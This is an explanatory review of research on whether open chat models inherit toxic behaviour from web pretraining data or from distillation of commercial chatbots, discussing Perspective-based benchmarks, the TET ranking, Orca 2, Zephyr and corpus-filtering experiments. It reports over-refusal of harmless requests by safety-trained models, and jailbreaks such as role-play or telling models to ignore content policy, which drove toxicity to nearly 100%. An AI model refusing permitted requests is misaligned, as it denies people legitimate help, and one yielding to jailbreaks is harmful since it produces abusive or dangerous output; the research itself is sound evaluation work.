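# Whether open language models inherit toxic behaviour from pretraining data and distillation

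## How a model can come by toxic behaviour, and how it is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one) of a text and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers of open language models publish the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can run the model or train it further. Open models differ widely in how readily they insult people or help with dangerous requests. Many people attribute this to the text a model first learned from, and expect a model trained on cleaner text to behave better. Others suspect that open chatbots picked up harmful behaviour from commercial ones, because developers often trained them on answers copied from a commercial chatbot and did no safety work afterwards.

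Toxicity and harmful compliance are different behaviours. Toxicity means rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit language, though in practice it means whatever a particular classifier scores as toxic. Harmful compliance means carrying out a harmful request. A model can politely explain how to poison a neighbour, so a low toxicity score is only weak evidence that a model refuses harmful requests.

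### From raw text to chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects a very large body of text, much of it from the web, called the pretraining corpus. The developer then adjusts the model's weights so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next in the text. This procedure does not favour polite text over abuse. If one forum reply in a thousand opens with a slur, the model predicts forum replies best by giving slurs about a thousandth of the probability at the start of a reply. Developers can filter the corpus to change what the model learns. A toxicity filter removes documents that a rule or classifier flags as toxic. A quality filter keeps documents, toxic or not, that resemble chosen reference texts, such as encyclopaedia articles.

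Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of requests and answers, so that it reliably answers. Whether it also learns to refuse requests depends on whether the training answers include refusals.

Safety training is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic language. Developers may train the model on written refusals, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings of different answers and train the model to give the better-rated kind more often. They often mix safety examples into the instruction data. After release, someone can download the finished chat model and tune it on new data, which adds another stage after safety training.

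### Where distillation comes in

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers can use it at any stage, but for open chatbots it has mostly meant instruction tuning on answers that a commercial model wrote. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the two main forms. The student can learn from text the teacher generated, or learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token.

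Suppose a user has sent an insult, and the teacher's probabilities for the first word of its reply are 0.90 for "Sorry", 0.08 for "Well" and 0.02 for an insult in return. A sampled answer contains just one of these words, usually "Sorry", and training lowers the loss −log p("Sorry"), where p is the student's probability. Probability matching uses the whole list. With q for the teacher's probabilities, the loss is

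−Σ q(a) log p(a) = H(q) + KL(q‖p),

summed over all candidate tokens a. H(q), the entropy of the teacher's distribution, does not depend on the student. Training can therefore only shrink the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student learns from this one position that the insult should get 0.02. *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which the student learns only how the teacher ranks the candidates.

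With endless samples from the same position, the two losses would agree on average, because the teacher would produce each word at the rate set by its probability. In practice, they differ in what a developer can inspect. A developer can search a file of sampled answers for insults and delete them, but under probability matching the student still learns the 0.02 probability even if every word of the training text is polite. Providers of commercial chatbots sell text and seldom expose the full probabilities, so copying from them usually means training on whole generated answers, which *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls sequence-level distillation.

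In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies probabilities at each point. This corrects mistakes that would never appear in the teacher's own answers. But Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student once the student's answer has gone wrong, and this could plausibly happen with refusals. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Qi and colleagues, who found that current safety training is shallow and tried to extend it past the first few tokens of an answer. A teacher that would have refused a harmful request at the first word may give continuing a higher probability than refusing once the student has written half the instructions.

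### Four meanings of inheritance

When people say that a model inherited bad behaviour from its data or its teacher, they may mean any of the following:

- *Copying.* The data contains harmful text, and the student learns to produce it. Example: a developer tunes a model on forum quarrels full of slurs, and it starts writing slurs.
- *Missing safety data.* The data contains no safety behaviour, so the base model's habits show through. Example: a base model tuned only on recipes and homework help explains bomb-making as readily as bread-making.
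- *Erosion.* The student already had safety training, and new data weakens it. Example: a chat model that refused to write phishing emails writes them after a company tunes it on ordinary support chats.
- *Hidden transfer.* A trait passes through data that shows no sign of it. Example: a hostile teacher writes nothing but lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists gives hostile answers.

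Harmful behaviour that results from missing safety data is hardly inherited from the teacher. It was already in the base model, and the teacher may have shown none of it. Erosion can also occur without any harmful behaviour in the teacher.

Experiments can separate the four causes. If a student copied its behaviour, deleting the harmful examples and retraining should remove it. Measuring the model before tuning separates erosion from missing safety data, because an eroded model is worse than it was before tuning, while a model that had no refusals in its training data behaves about as badly as its base. Hidden transfer leaves no harmful examples to delete, so to detect it, an experimenter has to generate the same kind of data with a teacher that lacks the trait and check whether the student still acquires it.

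### Scoring toxicity

Most older results on toxicity rely on the Perspective API, a free classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, along with scores for attributes such as threats and profanity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion.

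In *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known test that uses Perspective. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model is given the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which Perspective scores. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, so researchers report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. Researchers also use ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, to elicit hateful text from models and to test whether models can recognise it.

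Gehman and colleagues summarise the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 reaches 0.5. Some later work also gives the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. Here are invented scores for two prompts with four continuations each:

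| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55. Toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts drew a toxic continuation. The toxic fraction is one in eight, or 12.5%.

Much of the gap between these figures comes from sampling each prompt repeatedly. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts, which means that about half of those prompts produced at least one toxic continuation, not that half its output was toxic. Scores rise with the number of continuations drawn. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt for PPLM, a detoxification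 method that needs a lot of compute, and some of its lead over the other methods may come from that.

### What the classifier gets wrong

RealToxicityPrompts compared Perspective's ratings with the judgement of three researchers who worked on the paper. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. So the classifier was less reliable on machine-written text, which it was being used to grade.

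Perspective also makes systematic errors. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. Perspective gives inflated scores to African-American English, reclaimed slurs and harmless sentences that name an identity, such as "I am a gay man", and it misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. It scores German text higher than comparable text in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of an input. This hardly matters for a 20-token continuation, but it can miss toxic text later in a chatbot's long answer.

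Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, which no real body of text resembles. A rough calculation gives this objection some support. On the balanced collection, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, those odds shrink by a factor of 5/95 to about 0.21 to 1, a probability of 17%. The scores can still rank two models on the same test, but they are a poor measure of how much toxic text a model produces.

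Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored stored outputs from HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 models. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on toxic fraction, although its outputs had not changed. Scores copied from older papers are therefore nearly useless for comparison. Rescoring will also become impossible after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

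Another problem arises when developers filter a corpus with Perspective and then use it to grade the resulting model. Any abuse that the classifier misses stays in the corpus, and the classifier is likely to miss similar abuse in the model's output. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation, and it can make filtering look more effective than it is.

### Refusals and harmful compliance

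Perspective gives low scores to polite refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Suppose the model in the table refuses Prompt A all four times, scoring 0.05 each time, and responds to Prompt B as before. Its expected maximum toxicity drops from 0.55 to 0.225, and its toxicity probability drops from 50% to zero. The model may still be capable of writing the toxic continuation when someone phrases the request differently.

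Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DECODINGTRUST*, found what looks like this effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity probability was 32% for GPT-3.5 and 31% for GPT-4. On more toxic prompts written by GPT-4, with an average toxicity of 0.96 against 0.76, it fell to 13% and 19% respectively. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the more toxic prompts drew more refusals. In the older GPT-3 models, which had no RLHF, expected maximum toxicity rose by contrast from about 0.85 to 0.90. When the newer models were instructed to ignore content policy and be rude, their toxicity probability rose to between 98% and 100% even on non-toxic prompts, so the low scores had depended on the models refusing.

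A test of harmful compliance gives a model harmful requests and counts how often it carries them out. Huang and colleagues wrote requests on unsafe topics from a list of 45 and disguised them with jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to bypass safety training, such as role-play or a demand never to refuse. Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified each answer as a refusal or not. The o1, Claude and Gemini models of the time refused more than 90% of the requests, while Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, refused about 60%. Despite this gap, when Huang and colleagues scored the same answers with Perspective, they found no substantial difference in toxicity between open and proprietary models.

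The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), researchers steered models towards different emotional tones. Jailbreaks worked much more often on the "joyful" models than on neutral ones, but the joyful models used fewer toxic terms even when the jailbreaks worked.

Refusal rates can also mislead. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses a common shortcut, counting an answer as a refusal if it opens with one of a few stock phrases. This method would wrongly count an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so a fair test also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Huang and colleagues found that most models refused fewer than 5% of these requests outright, while the Claude models refused more. They also suggest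 that external filters may explain part of the proprietary models' lead. If so, some refusals come from the filters rather than the model, and a student model trained on the filtered answers would not have those filters itself.

### What it takes to show a cause

*TrustGPT* (2023) ranked eight chat models by toxicity. Alpaca, a Stanford model trained on text from an OpenAI model, scored lowest, and ChatGPT was among the higher scorers. This doesn't show that distillation reduces toxicity, because Alpaca and ChatGPT had different base models, instruction data and safety training, any of which could have produced the ranking. A difference that could account for an effect credited to another difference is called a confound. The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is also confounded, since OpenAI changed more between them than the safety training.

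To show that data caused a difference, an experimenter needs to train the same base model in the same way for the same length of time, give it the same test, and change only the data. Even tests that look alike can give different results. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 50% for the largest GPT-3 model on non-toxic prompts, while Wang and colleagues reported 31%. Both used 25 continuations and the same cut-off, but Wang and colleagues used a subset of the prompts and different settings for generating text, and Jigsaw had retrained Perspective between the two studies. The 19-point gap is larger than many of the effects that researchers attribute to training data.

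Gehman and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the standard. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on toxic web documents in one version and on non-toxic ones in another. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability rose from 48% to 77% after the toxic documents and fell to 23% after the non-toxic ones. On toxic prompts, it rose from 88% to 96% after the toxic documents and fell to 59% after the non-toxic ones. Since the starting model and the test were the same, the choice of documents is the obvious cause of the difference, and the rise after toxic documents is a clear case of copying.

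It is less clear which property of the documents caused the effect. Toxic web pages differ from other pages in subject and style as well as in rudeness, and all three changed together. Perspective was used both to sort the documents and to score the results, so the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues describe applies here too. GPT-2 is also tiny by present standards and had no safety training that the documents could have undone. To attribute the effect to toxicity in particular, an experimenter has to match the two sets of documents for topic and style, or add measured amounts of toxic text to an otherwise fixed corpus.

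## Open chat models compared on toxic prompts from real users

Gehman and colleagues could tie a change in toxicity to a change in training documents because they trained the models themselves. Published rankings usually compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2024) ranked eleven models by how toxic their answers were to prompts from real users. Newer models have since replaced all eleven, but the ranking is still useful because some of the models share a base, and comparing those pairs roughly tests both explanations.

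### How a million chats became 2,546 prompts

Luong and colleagues objected that older tests don't resemble the way people use chatbots. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, has models complete half a sentence from a web page, which few people ask a chatbot to do. They started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. It was gathered from about 210,000 IP addresses on two websites where people try out chatbots.

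Luong and colleagues first ran HateBERT, a classifier trained on about 1.5 million messages from controversial Reddit communities, over the opening response of each conversation. They kept a prompt if the response had a hate probability above 0.5, regardless of what the prompt said. This left 6,571 prompts, fewer than 1% of the conversations.

Next, Luong and colleagues had five open models answer all 6,571 prompts: Orca2-7B, Zephyr-7B-β, OpenChat 3.5, Llama2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1. ("7B" means seven billion weights.) Perspective scored each answer on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. For each attribute, they ranked the prompts by score for each model, averaged each prompt's five ranks and kept the top 1,000 prompts. The six lists overlapped heavily, so together they held 2,546 different prompts, which make up the Thoroughly Engineered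 Toxicity dataset, or TET.

The prompts range from mild requests for a poem in which one character insults another to long sexual or violent role-play, and some are jailbreaks. The Perspective classifier gave 630 of them low toxicity scores, below 0.3 on every attribute, but Llama2-7B-Chat answered 129 of these with text that scored above 0.3 on at least one.

### The ranking and what it seems to show

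| Model | Toxicity | Severe toxicity | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 17.9 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 18.3 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 24.4 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 27.6 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| Orca2-7B | 41.8 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
| Orca2-13B | 43.3 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 44.4 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 53.9 | 30.1 | 32.7 |
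| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 54.4 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 58.5 | 28.5 | 28.3 |

The figures appear to be average Perspective scores multiplied by 100, so a score of 54.4 doesn't mean that 54.4% of answers were toxic. An average also can't distinguish a model that refuses often from one that complies in milder language. As a hypothetical example, if every refusal scored 0.05 and every other answer scored 0.60, the three models would be equally toxic whenever they answered, and only their refusal rates would differ. Llama2-7B-Chat would reach its 23.0 by refusing 67% of the prompts, Orca2-7B its 41.8 by refusing 33%, and Mistral-7B its 54.4 by refusing 10%.

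The scores could support blaming either pretraining data or distillation. The three Llama 2 models scored lowest, perhaps because Meta, their developer, used a cleaner corpus. This would fit Luong and colleagues' claim that the huge amount of data behind language models exposes them to toxicity. But distillation could also be a source, since Orca 2 and Zephyr learned from the outputs of OpenAI models and scored far above ChatGPT.

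Luong and colleagues tested neither idea. They did not train any models or vary the training data. The conference version of their paper has the same scores and also includes no test of a cause. Investigating further requires looking up how the developers made each model.

### Orca 2 and Llama 2 Chat have the same base

Microsoft researchers built Orca 2 to reason well for its size (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023, *Orca 2*). They started from the Llama 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They trained these models first on FLAN-v2, a collection of existing language tasks, then on 5 million ChatGPT answers, and finally on about 1.8 million examples, mostly from GPT-4. They did no RLHF for safety.

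Orca 2 and Llama 2 Chat come from the same base models, so they had the same pretraining. Orca2-7B scored 18.8 points higher than Llama2-7B-Chat on TET, and Orca2-13B scored 25.0 points higher than Llama2-13B-Chat. Pretraining data cannot explain either gap, so the cause must be something that happened after pretraining or the way Luong and colleagues ran the test.

Nor was the shared corpus especially clean. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers deliberately left toxic text in, partly so that the model could learn tasks such as recognising hate speech. They ran a version of HateBERT on a 10% sample of the English documents, and about 0.2% scored 0.5 or higher. On ToxiGen, 21.3% of the 7B base model's outputs were toxic, against 23.0% for the first Llama and 22.3% for MPT, an open model from another company. The 13B base model did worse than the 7B one, at 26.1%. On TET the order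 of the chat versions is the reverse, with the 13B model scoring about 5 points lower. These are different tests, but it would be odd for the chat models to owe their low scores to their bases when the more toxic base produced the less toxic chat model. (The same developers argue that a less filtered corpus makes later safety training easier, a claim that controlled filtering experiments can address.)

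Meta's safety training is a much better candidate. The developers had annotators write prompts meant to provoke bad answers, along with safe answers to them, and trained the model on both. They then ran RLHF with a separate reward model for safety, which was trained on human choices of the safest answer and used to score new ones. Finally, they put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of prompts, collected the safer answers, and trained the model to give such answers without the instruction. This last step is also a kind of distillation, in which the model learns to be more cautious from its own answers.

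*Llama 2* also reports an experiment that comes much closer to showing cause. The developers trained six versions of the same base model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding a different share of roughly 100,000 safety examples to each, from none to all. As the share rose, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while helpfulness scores stayed level. However, Meta graded the answers with its own reward model, so the experiment has some of the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues describe for Perspective. The versions with more safety data also wrongly refused more often, though only about 0.05% of the time on ordinary requests and much more on 210 harmless requests written to look dangerous. Some of Llama 2 Chat's lead on TET may come from refusing mild requests, such as the insulting poem, that few people would mind it answering.

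Preference training does not automatically lower toxicity. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured models' toxicity on difficult RealToxicityPrompts items through instruction tuning and two methods of preference training. Toxicity rose slightly after instruction tuning, then fell slightly after preference training. The paper's explanation is that the answers people had preferred still contained toxic text. Meta, by contrast, collected preferences specifically about safety, using prompts meant to draw unsafe answers.

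### Did distillation make Orca 2 worse?

The gap between Orca 2 and Llama 2 Chat does not show that the ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers made Orca 2 toxic, because Luong and colleagues did not test the Llama 2 base model that both teams tuned. A base TET score of 55 would mean that Orca 2's training lowered toxicity, though by less than Meta's did, while a score of 30 would mean that Orca 2's training raised it.

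Mitra and colleagues lean towards the first possibility. They suggest that Orca 2 picked up some safety from its teachers, which had been through safety training, and from the content filters on the Microsoft service that supplied the answers. *Orca* (2023), the report on the previous model, gives a similar explanation for why that model wrote less toxic text than Vicuna, another distilled chatbot, when given toxic ToxiGen prompts. Neither team trained a version without the filters or with a teacher that had less safety training, so this remains a guess. But much of Orca 2's training data came from the first Orca, so if the guess is right for one model, it is probably right for both.

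Mitra and colleagues also compared the 13-billion-weight versions of Orca 2 and Llama 2 Chat. One language model simulated a user trying to get harmful content, and another judged the replies. Orca 2 produced violent content in 13.5% of cases against 0.2% for Llama 2 Chat, hateful content in 2.3% against 0.8%, and sexual content in 0.6% against none. In the violent category, the researchers found that Orca 2 tended to argue against the harmful position, which the judge counted as a failure, while safety-trained models tended to decline, which it counted as a success. Part of the gap in violent content therefore comes from how the models object. Orca 2 did far better in one jailbreak test, leaking its hidden guidelines in 24% of cases, against 70% for Llama 2 Chat.

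The ranking of the two models can also reverse on toxicity. For comparison with TET, Luong and colleagues made ToxiGen-S, a smaller version of ToxiGen in which each prompt contains seven statements about a minority group. They matched the toxicity of its prompts to that of TET's.

| Model | Toxicity on TET | Toxicity on ToxiGen-S |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 24.4 | 5.3 |
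| Orca2-7B | 41.8 | 8.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 53.9 | 18.5 |

All four models were less toxic on ToxiGen-S than on TET, partly because Luong and colleagues had chosen the TET prompts for drawing toxic answers. More surprisingly, Orca 2 scored lower than Llama 2 Chat on ToxiGen-S. Perspective's bias against sentences that name an identity may explain some of this, since a refusal that mentions the group could score higher than a bland reply that doesn't. Orca 2 may also have learned from its teachers to handle this subject well. In either case, Orca 2 was more toxic than Llama 2 Chat on TET, but that ranking doesn't hold for prompts in general.

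### Zephyr scores about the same as Mistral

Zephyr is a purer case of distillation without safety work. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tuned the Mistral 7B base model on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then used 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 had rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. For each prompt, the researchers trained Zephyr to make the top-rated answer more probable relative to a random one of the other three. They state that they did not consider safety, including whether the model produces harmful outputs.

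Zephyr scored 53.9 and Mistral 54.4, whereas Zephyr should have scored well above Mistral if distillation of this kind passed on much toxicity. The 0.5-point difference is well within chance. Perspective scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of an average over 2,546 prompts is at most 0.5/√2546, or about 1 point. The standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 1.4 points, assuming their scores are independent, so the 18.8-point gap between Orca 2 and Llama 2 Chat is far too large to be due to chance in sampling the prompts.

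Results on the other attributes are less consistent. Zephyr scored about 3 points higher than Mistral on identity attacks and on insults, 2 points higher on threats, 1 point higher on severe toxicity, and 4 points lower on profanity. Luong and colleagues ran each model only once, and their table has at least one suspicious entry, an insult score that is identical for Mistral-7B and Mixtral to three decimal places. A 3-point difference is therefore weak evidence that two models differ.

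A bigger problem is that Mistral released both a base model and an instruction-tuned version, and Luong and colleagues do not make clear which one they ran. "Mistral-7B-v0.1" is the usual name of the base model, but the other open models in the main comparison are chat models. If Luong and colleagues ran the base model, comparing Mistral with Zephyr shows the effect of all Zephyr's tuning, which left the average about the same. If they ran the instruction-tuned version, they compared two ways of tuning the same base model, and the result shows only that Zephyr's distillation did no worse than Mistral's own tuning.

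Even on the first reading, equal averages could result from two effects that cancel out. Training on GPT-3.5 outputs may have made Zephyr somewhat more polite, while instruction tuning also made it more likely to comply with abusive prompts. The equal averages are evidence against a large net effect, but separating the two effects would require a controlled comparison of several instruction datasets on one base model.

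There is no such pair for OpenChat 3.5, the highest scorer. Luong and colleagues cite a paper on training chat models with data of mixed quality, but they don't name version 3.5's base model or training data. Its score can't be used as evidence for or against distillation until someone compares it with a model whose training differs in a known way.

### Prompts, settings and classifiers

The way Luong and colleagues chose the prompts probably biased the comparison against the five open models whose answers they used for the selection. Suppose six models each give a toxic answer to any prompt half the time, at random, and an experimenter keeps the prompts on which most of the first five gave toxic answers. If those same answers are counted, the five will score above 50% on the kept prompts. The sixth will still score 50%, though it is no safer. Like the sixth model, ChatGPT and Gemini were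 not used to select the prompts. Luong and colleagues don't say whether they reused the selection answers for the final scores. Fresh answers would remove the effect of chance, but the selection would still favour prompts that exploit weaknesses the five had in common.

This bias can't explain Llama2-7B-Chat's low score, because that model was one of the five used to select the prompts. The bias may not be very large either, since Orca2-13B, which wasn't used in the selection, scored slightly higher than Orca2-7B, which was. But averaging the ranks could have widened the gap between Llama 2 Chat and the rest. A prompt that drew a toxic answer only from Llama 2 Chat would rank low for the other four and probably be left out, while one that drew toxic answers from the other four would probably be included. Scores for all 6,571 prompts would show how large this effect is.

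Settings also had a large effect. Luong and colleagues gave OpenChat a defensive system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which Meta had written for Llama 2 Chat. OpenChat's toxicity fell from 0.54 to 0.27. (They don't explain why it starts at 0.54 when the main table gives 58.5.) This 27-point drop is larger than the gap between Orca2-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat, and it required no training. On one jailbreak, though, the same kind of instruction raised Orca2-13B's toxicity from 0.55 to 0.62. Proprietary models also complicate the comparison because users reach them through a service that may have its own filters. Luong and colleagues describe Gemini as using one.

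They also picked out five jailbreak templates that each appeared in more than 20 prompts, and the models' ranking varied between templates. On a template that asks for promotional text for a pornographic video, ChatGPT scored 58.3 and Orca2-7B only 25.8. On an aggressive sexual role-play, ChatGPT scored 3.2 and Orca2-7B 44.5. A test set with more of the first kind of prompt would have made ChatGPT look worse and Orca 2 look better.

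The choice of classifier also matters. Luong and colleagues took 210 answers that Perspective had scored above 0.9 on at least one attribute and gave them to Llama Guard, an earlier version of the classifier that Huang and colleagues used for refusals. It marked only 49 as unsafe, and 68 after they rewrote its categories to match Perspective's definitions. They checked by hand and thought Llama Guard was wrong. That may be right, but the two tools were also built for different purposes. A vulgar insult in a story the user asked for is toxic by Perspective's definition, but a safety policy might well allow it.

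### Open and proprietary models in 2025

In 2024, the three Llama 2 Chat models scored lower on toxicity than both ChatGPT and Gemini, so open weights did not separate the toxic models from the others. A year later, Huang and colleagues found no substantial toxicity gap between open and proprietary models. They also reported that some open models matched or beat the leading proprietary ones on an overall trustworthiness score, which covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy as well as safety.

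The two studies used different prompts and different models, and neither reran the other's test, so they do not establish that open models caught up. TET consists of prompts that had already drawn hateful or obscene answers, so it leaves much more room for models' Perspective scores to differ than the disguised harmful requests that Huang and colleagues used. Running the 2025 models on TET before Perspective shuts down would help settle this question.

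## Filtering toxic text out of pretraining corpora

Orca 2 and Llama 2 Chat learned from the same pretraining corpus, so comparing them can't show the effect of a cleaner corpus. Measuring that effect requires pretraining models from scratch on different versions of a corpus. Pretraining is expensive, and the most thorough experiments described below, from 2021 and 2023, used models of about 1.5 billion weights, small even compared with the 7-billion-weight chat models tested on TET. In both experiments, removing documents that a classifier scored as toxic made the model write less toxic text. Removing documents that a classifier scored as low-quality, which the 2023 experiment also tried, did not reduce toxicity.

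### Toxic pages in GPT-2's training data

Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective over OpenAI's training corpus for GPT-2, about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit. Of these pages, 4.3%, or roughly 340,000, scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. The share was only 2.1% in a public replica of the corpus, even though OpenAI had tried to keep its own version clean. OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive and sexually explicit Reddit communities, but the list had gaps. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's pages had circulated on r/The_Donald, which Reddit quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it banned.

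Gehman and colleagues also compared models trained on different kinds of text. GPT-1 is about the size of GPT-2 but was trained on books, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 60%, compared with 48% for GPT-2. The researchers suggest that the books caused the difference, since GPT-1's corpus was highly toxic.

People often cite the same study for its comparison of CTRL and CTRL-Wiki, which the paper's description of its models shows are a single model. CTRL learned from many sources, each marked with a control token, and the researchers put the Wikipedia token before the prompt for CTRL-Wiki and the token for web links for CTRL. CTRL-Wiki had a toxicity probability of 44% on non-toxic prompts and 82% on toxic ones, against 50% and 85% for CTRL. Asking a model to write like Wikipedia therefore barely reduces toxicity once it has a prompt to continue. The paper at one point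 describes CTRL-Wiki as trained on just Wikipedia, but the comparison didn't test such a model, which might be much less toxic.

### Training on filtered web text

At DeepMind, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model of 1.4 billion weights from scratch four times. They used C4, a corpus of English pages from the public web archive Common Crawl. One model learned from all of it. For the other three, they scored every document with Perspective and dropped those above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. All four trained for the same 300,000 steps. The last three columns give the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, in percent:

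| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16 | 44 | 87 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 9 | 28 | 63 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 11 | 20 | 56 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 4 | 17 | 41 |

These thresholds are very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, the usual cut-off for toxic text, partly because C4 already excluded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. The 0.2 filter removed 15% of documents, so it discarded about 24 milder documents for each one that scored 0.5 or more.

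The milder documents seem to matter, though. The toxic share of C4 was a seventh that of GPT-2's corpus, yet the model trained on all of C4 was hardly less toxic than GPT-2 when prompted. It scored 44% against GPT-2's 48% on non-toxic prompts, and 87% against 88% on toxic ones. Without a prompt the gap was wider, at 16% against 33%. This is a loose comparison because the two models differ in size and design, but the 0.2 filter lowered the C4 model's figure on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 28%. One possible reason is that Perspective gives each document a single score, so a long article that quotes one insult may score only 0.3 even though the model still learns the insult from it.

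Checking the model's output reduced toxicity more than any of the training filters. Welbl and colleagues let the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and used a second classifier to pick an acceptable one, or the least toxic if none passed. Toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell to 31%, compared with 41% when they discarded 78% of the corpus. But anyone who downloads an open model can skip this check. For this reason, *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety work on open models has to start with the training data.

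### What people thought of the output

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the results, so they also had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations per setting. On average, the annotators also found less toxicity after filtering. But their ratings often differed from Perspective's highest scores, and after the strongest interventions they judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

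As real abuse becomes rarer, one would expect false alarms to make up a larger share of Perspective's flags. Suppose 1,000 continuations from an unfiltered model include 100 real insults and 10 harmless sentences that Perspective wrongly flags. One flag in eleven is false. If filtering leaves 5 insults and the same 10 harmless sentences, two flags in three are false. Many of the actual false alarms concerned identity. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Perspective therefore probably overstates the toxicity that remains in a heavily filtered model.

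Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text. The usual measure is the loss, which is −log p averaged over the tokens of a test text, as in training. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on documents that scored below 0.1 and by 0.9 on documents that scored 0.5 or more. Since e^−0.17 is about 0.84 and e^−0.9 is about 0.41, the filtered model assigned a typical token of clean text 84% of the probability that the unfiltered model did, and a typical token of toxic text 41%.

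The 0.2 filter raised the model's loss much less than the strictest filter did. With the 0.2 filter, loss rose from 2.30 to 2.33 on clean documents and from 2.62 to 3.16 on toxic ones. With the strictest filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted C4 about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

### Text by and about minorities

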